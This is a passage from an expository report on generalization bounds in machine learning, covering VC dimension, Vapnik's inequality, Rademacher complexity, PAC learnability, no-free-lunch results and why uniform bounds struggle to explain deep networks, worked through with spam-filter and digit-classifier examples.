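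With Hoeffding's margin, the filter's certificate would reach 50% only when the list had about 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. Learning algorithms have longer lists than that. For example, a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines in 28 × 28-pixel images multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so it has 785 adjustable numbers. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are up to 2²⁵¹²⁰ different classifiers, and the margin for 10,000 training images is 93 percentage points. With 8-bit numbers, the margin would be 47 points, although the classifiers would behave almost identically.

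The bound depends on rounding in this way because it adds up the failure probabilities of classifiers that fail on the same samples. Two classifiers that differ only in the last bit of one weight label nearly every image the same way, so nearly the same samples give misleading error estimates for both. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* accordingly says that the richness of the set matters, not the number of rules in it. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the plain union bound does not apply to infinite classes and is likely to give very poor estimates for large finite ones.

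### Unequal shares of δ

The M predictors need not get equal shares of δ. In the theorem that Langford applied to the rain classifier, each predictor h has a weight P(h) fixed in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. If the bound for h may fail with probability P(h)·δ, the total is still at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

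This is the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor because users usually give simple predictors more weight. A filter with half of the total weight has a margin of 1.36 points on 10,000 e-mails, hardly more than if it were the only candidate. A filter with a billionth of the weight has a margin of 3.4 points.

Unequal weights also allow an infinite list. The numbers 1/(k(k + 1)) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, so a designer can rank infinitely many filters and give the k-th filter the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The millionth filter then has a margin of 3.9 points, one point more than on a list of a million filters with equal weights.

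The weights may express any preference among predictors. If that preference turns out to be wrong, the bound is still valid and is only looser for the predictor that the algorithm picks. Langford proves that no one can improve the Occam bound without extra information. One systematic way to assign the weights is to encode each predictor and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

Weights do not help with a class such as all linear classifiers with real-valued coefficients. The members of such a class cannot be put in a list, so almost all of them would get a weight of zero and an infinite margin.

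### Counting labellings

Vapnik and Chervonenkis handled infinite classes by counting the different ways the predictors can label a sample. Suppose a filter marks an e-mail as spam if its share of capital letters exceeds a threshold t. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but in a sample of 10,000 e-mails with different shares, moving t changes a label only when t passes one of the 10,000 values. The class can therefore label the sample in only 10,001 ways, and all thresholds in the same gap make the same mistakes on it.

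The growth function τ(n) is the largest number of ways a class can label n points, over all choices of the points. It is n + 1 for the thresholds and 2ⁿ for a class that can produce every labelling.

The VC dimension d is the largest n at which τ(n) = 2ⁿ. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can give a single e-mail either label, but given two e-mails, it cannot mark only the one with fewer capitals as spam. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have a labelling that no line produces. A linear classifier with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1, so the classifier of fours and nines has a VC dimension of 785.

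Above d points, the count grows much more slowly. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number of ways a class with VC dimension d can label n points is at most the number of subsets containing d or fewer of those points. For n ≥ d, this number is at most (en/d)ᵈ, a polynomial in n. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, stresses that the logarithm of the growth function must either increase linearly with n forever or stay below a logarithmic curve.

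There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 20,000 images, and the natural logarithm of that number is 13,863. By the lemma, the logarithm of the number of labellings that linear classifiers can produce is at most 3,327. Some texts use the simpler bound (n + 1)ᵈ, whose logarithm here is 7,774, more than twice as large.

### The imagined second sample

One cannot simply replace M with τ(n). The inequality concerns the risk, and two classifiers that agree on the 10,000 training images may have different risks because they may disagree on other images. The proof removes the risk by introducing a hypothetical second sample, called the ghost sample. The argument has four steps.

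1. Imagine a second batch of n images from the same source. If a classifier's risk is far above its training error, its error rate on the second batch will probably also be far above its training error. More precisely, the number of mistakes on the second batch is at least its expected value with probability above 1/4, provided the risk is above 1/n. So the probability that some classifier has a misleading training error is at most four times the probability that some classifier does much worse on the second batch than on the first. As the tutorial *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* explains, what remains depends only on the outputs of the classifiers on two samples.

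2. Only 2n images now matter, so any two classifiers that label all of them alike count as one. At most τ(2n) different cases are left.

3. All 2n images come independently from the same distribution, so which of them landed in the real batch is a matter of chance. Fix the 20,000 images and one labelling with 500 mistakes, and deal the images at random into two halves. The real half will contain about 250 of the mistakes, and the probability that it contains 200 or fewer is about four in a million. This calculation does not involve the unknown distribution.

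4. Add up these probabilities over the τ(2n) labellings, as in the ordinary union bound, and use the Sauer–Shelah lemma to limit τ(2n).

The 1/4 in the first step comes from a fact that Anthony and Shawe-Taylor stated in 1993 and Greenberg and Mohri proved in 2014, according to *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021).

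### Vapnik's inequality and its constants

Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the result with explicit constants. In this report's notation, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in a class of VC dimension d,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n).

For the threshold filters, with d = 1 and n = 10,000, the margin is 3.7 points. For the linear classifier of fours and nines, d(ln(2n/d) + 1) is 3,327 and ln(1/δ) is 3, so the margin is √0.333, or 57.7 points. If the classifier made 200 mistakes on its 10,000 training images, its certificate is 59.7%, which is above the 50% error rate of random guessing. The certificate would fall below 50% at about 16,000 images, and a margin of 10 points would require about 660,000 images.

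Requiring higher confidence barely increases the margin in this setting. If δ falls from 0.05 to one in a million, ln(1/δ) rises by 11, which is small compared with the capacity term of 3,327, and the margin grows by a tenth of a point.

The constants differ from text to text. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* (Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi) and *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) multiply the failure probability by 4. This adds ln 4 to a sum of more than 3,300, so the margin is still 57.7 points. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* multiplies the whole sum by 8, which raises the margin to 163 points. For a class of this size, a constant outside the logarithm matters far more than one inside it and can make the bound vacuous. Anyone who quotes "the VC bound" for a model should therefore say which version they used.

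Vapnik noted that his inequality is governed by the rules in the class with a risk near 1/2, whose error counts vary the most. For small error rates he gave a second inequality. If E stands for the quantity under the square root above, its margin is 2E(1 + √(1 + R̂/E)), which for a small R̂ shrinks in proportion to E instead of √E. A low error rate brought the same gain in the fixed-predictor bounds, but here the gain requires a larger sample. For the linear classifier with 2% training error, the second margin is 135 percentage points at 10,000 images and falls below the first only at about 100,000.

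*A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (Portier, 2026) improves the constants of this second type of bound. The best earlier version multiplied the failure probability by 4τ(2n), and Portier's proof reduces this factor to 1.5τ(2n) by avoiding the step with the 1/4. The change makes no visible difference for the linear classifier, because the factor is again inside the logarithm. More usefully, the proof also shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that makes no training errors has a risk of at most log₂(τ(2n)/δ)/n. For a linear classifier that separated all 10,000 images perfectly, this bound would be 48%, compared with 57.7% from Vapnik's first inequality and 133% from the second.

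### Adjusting the capacity

A designer who can calculate the whole right-hand side of the bound can choose the class that makes it small. Vapnik called this structural risk minimization. The designer arranges classes of predictors in a nested sequence of increasing VC dimension. The algorithm finds the predictor with the lowest training error in each class, then selects the one with the lowest bound. As the classes grow, the training error falls and the margin that the bound adds to it rises, so the best choice usually lies in the middle.

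Suppose a designer ranks the 784 pixels by importance before seeing the data, and the algorithm fits linear classifiers to the first 4, 19, 99 and 784 of them. The training errors in this table are invented, and the margins come from Vapnik's first inequality with δ/4 for each class.

| Pixels used | VC dimension | Training error | Margin | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 7.1 points | 27.1% |
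| 19 | 20 | 8% | 12.7 points | 20.7% |
| 99 | 100 | 4% | 25.2 points | 29.2% |
| 784 | 785 | 2% | 57.7 points | 59.7% |

The method selects the classifier with 19 pixels, although that classifier makes four times as many training errors as the largest one. The classifier with 99 pixels may well have a lower true risk. Because the method minimizes a bound, it will favour classes that are too small if the margins are much too large.

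Dividing δ among the classes is another use of the union bound. For an infinite sequence, Bartlett and colleagues give the k-th class a share proportional to 1/k², which adds a term of order √(ln k/n) to its error estimate. They also show that the penalty can come from any estimate that is a valid upper bound on the risk with high probability, not only one based on the VC dimension, and that better estimates lead to better selection.

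Vapnik listed three ways to build a nested sequence for neural networks: adding hidden units, raising a limit on the size of the weights, and reducing the smoothing applied to the inputs. Limiting the weights is equivalent to weight decay, a standard training method that adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. Ordinary training gave 5.1% test error on the postal digits, of which people misread about 2.5%. A method with a special form of weight decay lowered the test error to 4.1%, and one based on smoothing lowered it to 3.95%.

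*Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, a more detailed study from the same period by Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, used 1,200 images of handwritten digits, each 16 × 16 pixels, half for training and half for testing. It defined the effective capacity of a linear classifier with weight decay of strength γ as the sum of λ/(λ + γ) over all directions in weight space, where λ measures how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A direction in which the training images hardly vary has a small λ and adds almost nothing to the capacity.

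At the best γ, the effective capacity was a third of its nominal value, and the test error fell from 12.7% to 6.3%. Smoothing the images as well reduced the error to 4.3%. Adding products of pairs of pixels as inputs then raised the number of weights to 66,049. With weight decay and smoothing, this larger classifier had an effective capacity of only 196, far below its number of weights, and a test error as low as 0.8%, or about 5 mistakes in 600.

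The group also found that the guaranteed risk and the test error reached their minimum at the same γ. This is evidence that the bound has the right shape, but not that its values are informative. According to a figure caption, the guaranteed risk "has been rescaled to fit in the figure". With 600 examples and a capacity of about 86, a third of the nominal 257, Vapnik's formula gives a margin of about 73 percentage points, while the test errors in that figure are around 10%. Some of the reported test errors are also slightly optimistic if the test set was used to choose γ, and the paper recommends a further independent set in that case.

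This practice also departs from the theorem because the effective capacity depends on the training images, whereas Vapnik's inequality requires the VC dimension of a class fixed in advance. McDonald and colleagues say that this dimension is hard or impossible to calculate except in a few special cases, and they list support vector machines, multi-layer neural networks and random forests among the classes for which it is unavailable.

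Vapnik, Levin and LeCun proposed measuring the VC dimension by simulation, and Guyon and colleagues used their method. The experimenter generates 2n examples, splits them into two halves, reverses the labels of one half and trains the classifier on everything. A class with a high capacity can fit both halves, so its error rates on them, measured with the correct labels, will be very different. Repeating this for several values of n gives a curve of the difference against n, and the estimate is the VC dimension whose theoretical curve fits it best. McDonald and colleagues later proved that the estimate is close to the true VC dimension with high probability. One may therefore use the estimate plus a small allowance in the VC bound, after adding to δ the probability that the estimate is off by more than the allowance. The user must still know an upper limit on the VC dimension beforehand, and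 the training algorithm must find the best fit to the altered labels.

### Fitting random signs

An experimenter who is going to train on altered labels anyway does not need the VC dimension. The growth function is a maximum over all possible sets of points, so it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. Bartlett and colleagues first consider replacing it with the number of labellings that the class can produce on the actual sample. Their theorem allows this but multiplies the logarithm of the count by 12, so the replacement improves the bound only when the class produces far fewer labellings on the sample than in the worst case. Counting the labellings is also difficult in practice.

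Their other proposal is to measure directly how well the class fits noise. For each training example i, flip a fair coin to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the predictor whose losses ℓᵢ(h) line up best with the signs, and average over many rounds of coin flips:

M = average over signs of max over h of (2/n) · Σ σᵢ ℓᵢ(h).

This is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample, up to a conventional factor of 2, and it is named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the class,

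R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + M + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

Under the zero-one loss, the maximization is ordinary training after reversing the label of every example whose sign is +1. If the lowest error rate that any predictor in the class achieves on the resulting random labels averages e, then M = 1 − 2e. A single fixed predictor gets half of the random labels wrong on average, so M = 0. A class that can fit any random labels perfectly has e = 0 and M = 1, which makes its bound vacuous.

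If the spam filter's class can get the error on randomly reversed labels down to 45%, then M is 10 points, the last term is 4.1 points, and the filter's certificate is 16.1%. The owner can calculate this without knowing the VC dimension, and a class that is rich in principle but behaves simply on real e-mails gets a lower certificate as a result.

A variant that takes less computation reverses the labels of the first half of the sample and trains only once. Bartlett and colleagues call the resulting quantity the maximal discrepancy. The last term of its bound is 6.4 points for 10,000 examples, because a single split is less informative than an average over many.

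The definition uses the lowest error, so it requires finding the best predictor in the whole class for each set of random labels. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that this is NP-hard for some classes, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Practical training algorithms may find a good predictor but miss the best one. The measured e is then too high and M is too low, which makes the certificate look better than it should. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies if the algorithm finds the best predictor in a smaller class. That class must be the same for every set of labels, so the theorem doesn't cover an algorithm that gets stuck in different places on different data.

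### Inverting the hypergeometric tail

For classes with a known VC dimension, much of the looseness in the classical bounds comes from how the proof estimates probabilities. The third step of the ghost-sample argument randomly splits a fixed set of mistakes between two batches, and the number in the real batch has a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Vapnik's proof replaces the tail of this distribution with an exponential formula. Leboeuf and colleagues calculate the tail exactly, as the Clopper–Pearson method does for the binomial tail.

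Let the real sample have n examples and the imagined one n′. For a predictor with k training errors, find the smallest number K of mistakes among all n + n′ examples at which the probability of k or fewer in the real sample is at most δ/(4τ(n + n′)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every predictor in the class,

R(h) ≤ (K − 1 − k)/n′.

The right-hand side of the theorem is 1/n′ if the formula gives less than that. The linear classifier has k = 200. With an imagined sample of 10,000 images, K is about 5,000 out of 20,000. Subtracting k leaves about 4,800 mistakes in the imagined half, so the bound is 48%, compared with Vapnik's 59.7%.

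The second improvement comes from optimizing n′. Earlier proofs set n′ equal to n, but the imagined sample is never collected, so it can have any size. A larger n′ makes the error rate on the imagined sample a more precise estimate of the risk, but it also increases the number of labellings. Leboeuf and colleagues found that the best n′ is about four times n when the error rate is below about 10%, and that optimizing n′ tightened the bound by 8% to 10% across 880 combinations of settings. With n′ = 40,000, the linear classifier's certificate falls from 48% to 43%. The user must choose n′ before seeing k, for example by guessing the number of errors in advance.

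The following certificates are for linear classifiers on 784 pixels, with 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05.

| Version | No training errors | 200 training errors |
|---|---|---|
| *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* | 163% | 165% |
| Vapnik, first inequality | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Portier | 48% | 137% |
| Leboeuf and colleagues, n′ = 40,000 | 37% | 43% |

Only the last version gives a two-class certificate below 50% in both columns, and even that is a long way from the 2% observed.

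Leboeuf and colleagues compare the bounds for a smaller class, with a VC dimension of 50, which they consider about right for a medium-sized decision tree. With 2,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, their bound is 0.165. The best earlier bound, by Olivier Catoni, is 0.300, and Vapnik's two inequalities give 0.370 and 0.547. With a training error of 10%, their bound drops below one half at about 565 examples and Catoni's at about 1,260. A bound by Gábor Lugosi, which uses a technique called chaining, has a better theoretical rate but is vacuous in these comparisons until about 100,000 examples.

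These results are intended for decision trees, rule lists and similar models, which people prefer where safety or health is at stake because they can read them. The VC dimension of such models is small enough, and well enough understood, for a certificate to be informative. It is probably the wrong measure for very large neural networks.

The probability calculations can't be tightened much further. The factor of 4 could at best become 2, which would change the linear classifier's bound by far less than a tenth of a point. The steps that still loosen the bound substantially are the sum over labellings, which counts similar predictors as separate risks, and the growth function, which is calculated for the worst set of points that any distribution could produce.

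## Worst-case guarantees and how a computed bound differs

Vapnik's margin depends only on n, δ and the VC dimension, so a designer can calculate it before collecting any images. For a designer with 10,000 images, the inequality bounds the risk of whatever classifier the training produces. A designer can also start from an acceptable margin and use the inequality to find a number of images that is large enough to achieve it. The theory of PAC learnability is about such sample sizes, which have to be sufficient whatever the data turn out to be.

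### A sample size fixed in advance

A class of predictors is PAC learnable if some algorithm A and some function n(α, δ) have the following property. For every accuracy α, every failure probability δ and every distribution D, a sample S of at least n(α, δ) examples gives

Pr( R(A(S)) ≤ R(h*) + α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where h* is the predictor in the class with the lowest risk. The smallest sample size that works is the sample complexity of the class. Valiant's original version assumed that h* makes no errors at all, which theorists call the realizable case.

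A class of two-way classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. A sufficient sample size is C(d + ln(1/δ))/α², which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, quote with C as an unspecified universal constant. Vapnik's inequality gives an actual number. Suppose the algorithm returns the classifier ĥ with the lowest training error. The inequality covers ĥ, so the risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus the margin. That training error is no higher than the training error of h*. Since h* does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor limits how far its training error can rise above its risk. Together, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

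R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + √((d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

For the linear classifier of fours and nines, the first square root is 10 percentage points and the second is 0.15 with 660,000 images. A designer who plans to collect that many can promise in advance that the trained classifier's error rate will probably be within about 10.2 percentage points of the best linear classifier's.

A computed bound instead takes a sample and gives an error limit for one predictor. The limit does not involve h*, so it doesn't show whether a better classifier was available. The PAC guarantee does not give an error rate, so if the best linear classifier is wrong 45% of the time, a learner within 10 points of it is useless but still satisfies the guarantee.

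A bound computed after testing is also tighter when the error rate is low, whereas a sample size fixed in advance has to allow for a high one. Suppose a tester wants a margin of one point on held-out e-mails, using the exact binomial bound. A tester who must choose the number of e-mails in advance needs nearly 7,000, because the filter might be wrong half the time. If the filter turns out to be wrong only 2% of the time, a little over 800 would have been enough.

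### Every distribution, every predictor, every input

A guarantee can be "worst-case" in at least three senses: it can hold for every distribution, for every predictor in a class, or for every input. A bound with confidence level 1 − δ holds for every distribution, as long as the examples are an i.i.d. sample. It holds for every predictor in the class only if it is uniform over the class. It does not hold for every input, because the risk is an average over inputs.

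Bounding the error at every input requires a different method. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, trains a neural network to imitate a known function, such as a control law that is too slow to compute on the machine it controls. A program searches the whole input range for the point where the network and the function differ most. The method adds this point to the training set, retrains the network and repeats. The largest difference found in the final search bounds the error at every input, provided that the search finds the true maximum. This bound has no δ because it doesn't rely on a random sample. Bemporad proves that one standard search algorithm gets within any chosen tolerance of the maximum after enough steps, provided that neither the network nor the function changes too abruptly.

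This method needs a function that the designer can evaluate anywhere, and nobody can look up the correct label of every possible e-mail. Even if someone could, the maximum error would be of little use for a spam filter, because under the zero-one loss a single misfiled message makes it 1.

| Guarantee | Every distribution | Every predictor in the class | Every input | Every sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
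| Held-out bound | yes | no | no | no |
| VC bound | yes | yes | no | no |
| PAC sample size | yes | no, only the algorithm's output | no | no |
| Worst-case regression | needs no distribution | no, only the trained network | yes | needs no random sample |

A bound that is valid for every distribution can still vary in size between distributions. The Rademacher bound adapts to the sample, but the VC margin is the same size for all distributions, so it has to be large enough for the worst of them.

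### No free lunch

The worst distribution can leave any learner with a high risk, even after many examples. Suppose there are 20,000 possible images, all equally likely, and each is labelled by a fair coin flip. A learner gets 10,000 examples, so it sees at most half of the images. The labels it sees carry no information about the others, so any algorithm is wrong on half of the unseen images on average. Its risk, averaged over all possible labellings, is therefore at least ½ × ½, or 25%.

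Since the average over labellings is at least 25%, every algorithm has some fixed labelling of the images on which its expected risk is at least 25%, even though the labelling itself is a rule with no errors. Because the risk can't exceed 1, the risk on that labelling is also at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This result is the no-free-lunch theorem, and the same argument works for any n, with 2n possible inputs, so no algorithm can learn every rule from a limited number of examples.

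The usual response is to assume that a good rule lies in a restricted class. This doesn't help if the class can label some set of 2n points in every possible way, because it then contains all the labellings in the argument. A class with infinite VC dimension can do this for every n, so no finite sample size is enough. Linear classifiers on 784 pixels can label some sets of 784 images in every way. With 392 examples, any algorithm therefore has an expected risk of at least 25% on some distribution that a linear classifier labels perfectly.

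### Why the VC rate is unavoidable

A sample of 10,000 examples with only 785 different images contains each image about 13 times, so a learner can memorize the labels. Noise in the labels makes the problem difficult again. Suppose a fair coin decides the label afresh each time an image appears. Every classifier then has a risk of 50%. But linear classifiers can label 785 suitable images in every possible way, so one of them gives each image the label it had most often in the sample. Its training error is about 39%, which is 11 percentage points below its risk.

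In general this gap is about 0.4√(d/n). A uniform bound that is valid for every distribution must therefore add at least 11 percentage points to the training error of a linear classifier with 39% error on 10,000 images. Vapnik's inequality adds 57.7 points, about five times as much, so better proofs could reduce the margin, but it would still depend on √(d/n).

Learners face a similar limit. Suppose a coin flip sets each image's preferred label in advance, and that label appears 60% of the time. The best classifier has a risk of 40%. No algorithm can do better than choose the label it has seen more often for each image, and with 13 labels per image, that choice is wrong for about 23% of the images. Each wrong choice raises the error rate on that image from 40% to 60%, so the learner's risk is about 4.6 percentage points above the best possible. If the learner gets more examples, an adversary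 can make the preferred labels hard to identify again by moving the 60% closer to 50%. The excess risk then shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n). Leboeuf and colleagues trace lower bounds of this order to Vapnik and to Anthony and Shawe-Taylor, and they credit Kontorovich and colleagues with the optimal version in 2019. In the realizable case, the unavoidable rate is d/n.

These theorems prove that a bad distribution exists, but they imply very little about photographs of handwritten digits. In the construction, the label of one image gives no information about the label of any other, and the noise level is tuned to the sample size. Real images of a four mostly look alike, and people agree on nearly all of the labels. A much smaller bound for the digit distribution would not contradict the lower bound, but it would have to use some information about that distribution, either from an assumption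 or from the sample.

### Learning rates for one distribution at a time

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that the PAC model lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, while in practice the data source stays the same as the learner collects more data. They therefore study how fast the expected risk falls for each distribution. A class is universally learnable at rate r(n) if one algorithm achieves an expected risk of at most C·r(cn) for every realizable distribution. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution, whereas the PAC model requires the same constants for all distributions.

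Suppose one e-mail filter in a list of a million makes no errors and every other filter has a risk of at least 1%. The probability that a given imperfect filter classifies n e-mails without a mistake is at most 0.99ⁿ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one imperfect filter does so is at most 10⁶ × 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.2% at 2,000 e-mails and one in 12 million at 3,000. An algorithm that picks any filter that made no mistakes on the sample will then almost certainly pick the perfect one. The learning curve, which plots the risk against the sample size, falls exponentially.

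The filter's owner can't claim this, because they don't know that every other filter has a risk of at least 1%. For a clean record on 3,000 e-mails, the union bound gives an upper bound of 0.56% on the filter's risk. The PAC rate is slow for the same reason, because at each sample size n an adversary can choose a distribution under which some filters have a risk of about 1/n and are hard to rule out.

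Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues prove that only three universal rates are possible for a class of three or more classifiers: the expected risk falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The rate depends on whether certain infinite trees exist. In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and every finite path agrees with some classifier in the class. Exponential learning is possible exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. The threshold filters have one, because whichever label an e-mail gets, an interval of possible thresholds remains and another e-mail can split it. This rules out the exponential rate, and their rate is 1/n. The class of all functions is in the slowest category. Some algorithm eventually learns any rule, but for any proposed rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the algorithm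 is slower.

The theorem covers the realizable case with two labels. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves the same three-way division for any bounded number of labels. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) describes a multiclass problem where the universal rate is exponential but the uniform rate is only linear.

Universal rates help explain why measured learning curves often fall faster than PAC theory predicts. They do not give a computable error bound, because the constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution. To bound the error at points along the curve, a practitioner can train on samples of increasing size and apply a held-out bound to each resulting predictor.

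### An optimal rate with a useless constant

Even for the worst distribution, the bound with the best rate does not always have the smallest value. Vapnik's margin has a factor of ln(2n/d) + 1 under the square root that the lower bound lacks. Chaining, the technique behind Lugosi's bound, removes this factor. It approximates the class by a series of finite lists, each finer than the last, and applies the union bound to the small differences between successive lists. Similar classifiers then no longer count as separate risks, and the margin has the optimal order √(d/n).

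For the linear classifier with 10,000 images, chaining removes a factor of only 4.2. If nothing else changed, this would roughly halve the margin, from 57.7 to 28 points. But the chaining proof also introduces a constant of 24 and several other factors, which bring Lugosi's margin to about 1,430 points. That margin would fall below 100 points only with about two million images, when Vapnik's would be about 6 points.

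Chaining gives the smaller bound once n is large enough, because its margin has no logarithm. To find out how large, Leboeuf and colleagues set the two bounds on the average gap equal and dropped a few small terms, each time in favour of chaining. The logarithm in Vapnik's bound then has to reach about 776, which requires n to be about 10³³⁵ times the VC dimension, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The chaining theorem establishes how the worst-case gap grows with d and n, but it is of no practical use for computing certificates.

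### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks clearly show the difference between the worst case and one benign distribution. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One of their networks had 1,649,402 parameters, far more than the number of training images. Without explicit regularization (techniques such as weight decay that are meant to limit capacity), it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

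They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten categories. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

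This rules out many bounds without any calculation of capacity. If the allowance ε depends only on the network design, n and δ, it is the same in both CIFAR10 experiments. With random labels, the gap between risk and training error is about 90 points, so a valid ε must be at least that large, even for the network trained on the true labels, whose gap is about 14 points. The Rademacher bound is also vacuous for a class that fits random labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about uniform stability, a measure of how much an algorithm's output can change when one example changes. It depends only on the algorithm, not on the labels.

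Regularization improved test accuracy but did not reliably restrict networks to a class too simple to fit random labels. On the true labels, random cropping and weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of the performance did not depend on them. On ImageNet, a network trained with regularization still fitted about 90% of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception and failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

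*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, under the classical theory, if the networks effectively came from a simple class, the gap between risk and training error would have to be small. Random labels force a high risk on any predictor, so the training error would also have been high, but it was not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the experiment shows only that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail to generalize. A useful bound must depend on some quantity that differs between the network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels.

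### A bad sample for every classifier

Many researchers responded by shrinking the class to the networks that training on real photographs tends to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that this approach can fail even when the class is as small as possible, containing only the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples.

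The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label of +1 or −1, and very many coordinates that contain only random noise. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This gives the right weights on the signal coordinates and a sum of random noise on the others. The classifier computes a score for each input and predicts the score's sign as the label.

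With the chosen constants, the signal moves the score of a new input 4 units in the right direction. The noise adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 1 if there are 10,000 examples and ten million noise coordinates. The classifier is therefore wrong on about 4 new inputs in 100,000. For a training input, the weights include that input's own noise, which adds about 32 units in the right direction, for a total of 36.

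If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and leave the signal and label unchanged, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A two-sided uniform bound limits the gap between empirical and true risk in both directions. It may exclude a set of samples with total probability δ, but on every remaining sample it must hold for every classifier the algorithm returns on any remaining sample. Excluding one sample from each pair of a sample and its reversal would remove half of all samples, so if δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on that sample has an empirical risk of 100% on the reversal and a true risk near 0, so the margin must be nearly 100 points. The bound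 is therefore vacuous even though every classifier in the class has a tiny true risk.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to classify them by sphere. Its test error fell steadily as the number of training examples grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that training in general finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities around the training points.

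They also evaluated published bounds based on the size of the weights, using networks trained on handwritten digits. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With sixteen times as many examples, the error would be about a third as large and the bound more than six times as large. These results came from networks that updated their weights after every example. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so this growth does not hold in general.

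The theorem does not rule out a purely one-sided uniform bound, which is all a certificate needs. An upper bound on the risk only has to guard against predictors that look better than they are, whereas the classifier in the linear example looks much worse on the reversed sample than it really is. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they add that existing techniques bound both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples. A held-out bound avoids this problem because it concerns only one classifier. The theorem also leaves open whether uniform bounds work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

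### Bounding a simpler predictor nearby

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few adjustable numbers and no errors, and an ordinary uniform bound for it is small. Negrea and colleagues turn this idea into a general defence of uniform bounds. They compare the learned predictor ĥ with a surrogate Q, a simpler predictor that behaves much like it, and split the gap into three parts:

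R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = [R(ĥ) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(ĥ)].

A uniform bound only has to cover the middle part, which involves the surrogate alone. The last part arises because Q, being simpler, usually fits the training data less well than ĥ does. In the linear example, the last part is zero and the first is about 4 in 100,000.

Their main application is linear regression with more input features than examples, where the learner fits its training targets exactly, including the noise. They prove that two-sided uniform bounds fail here too, for any class that contains the learned predictor with probability above 2/3. Their surrogate is the predictor that the same algorithm would have learned from noise-free targets. The surrogate's uniform bound goes to zero under conditions on how the features vary, and they obtain an upper bound on the expected risk of the original predictor.

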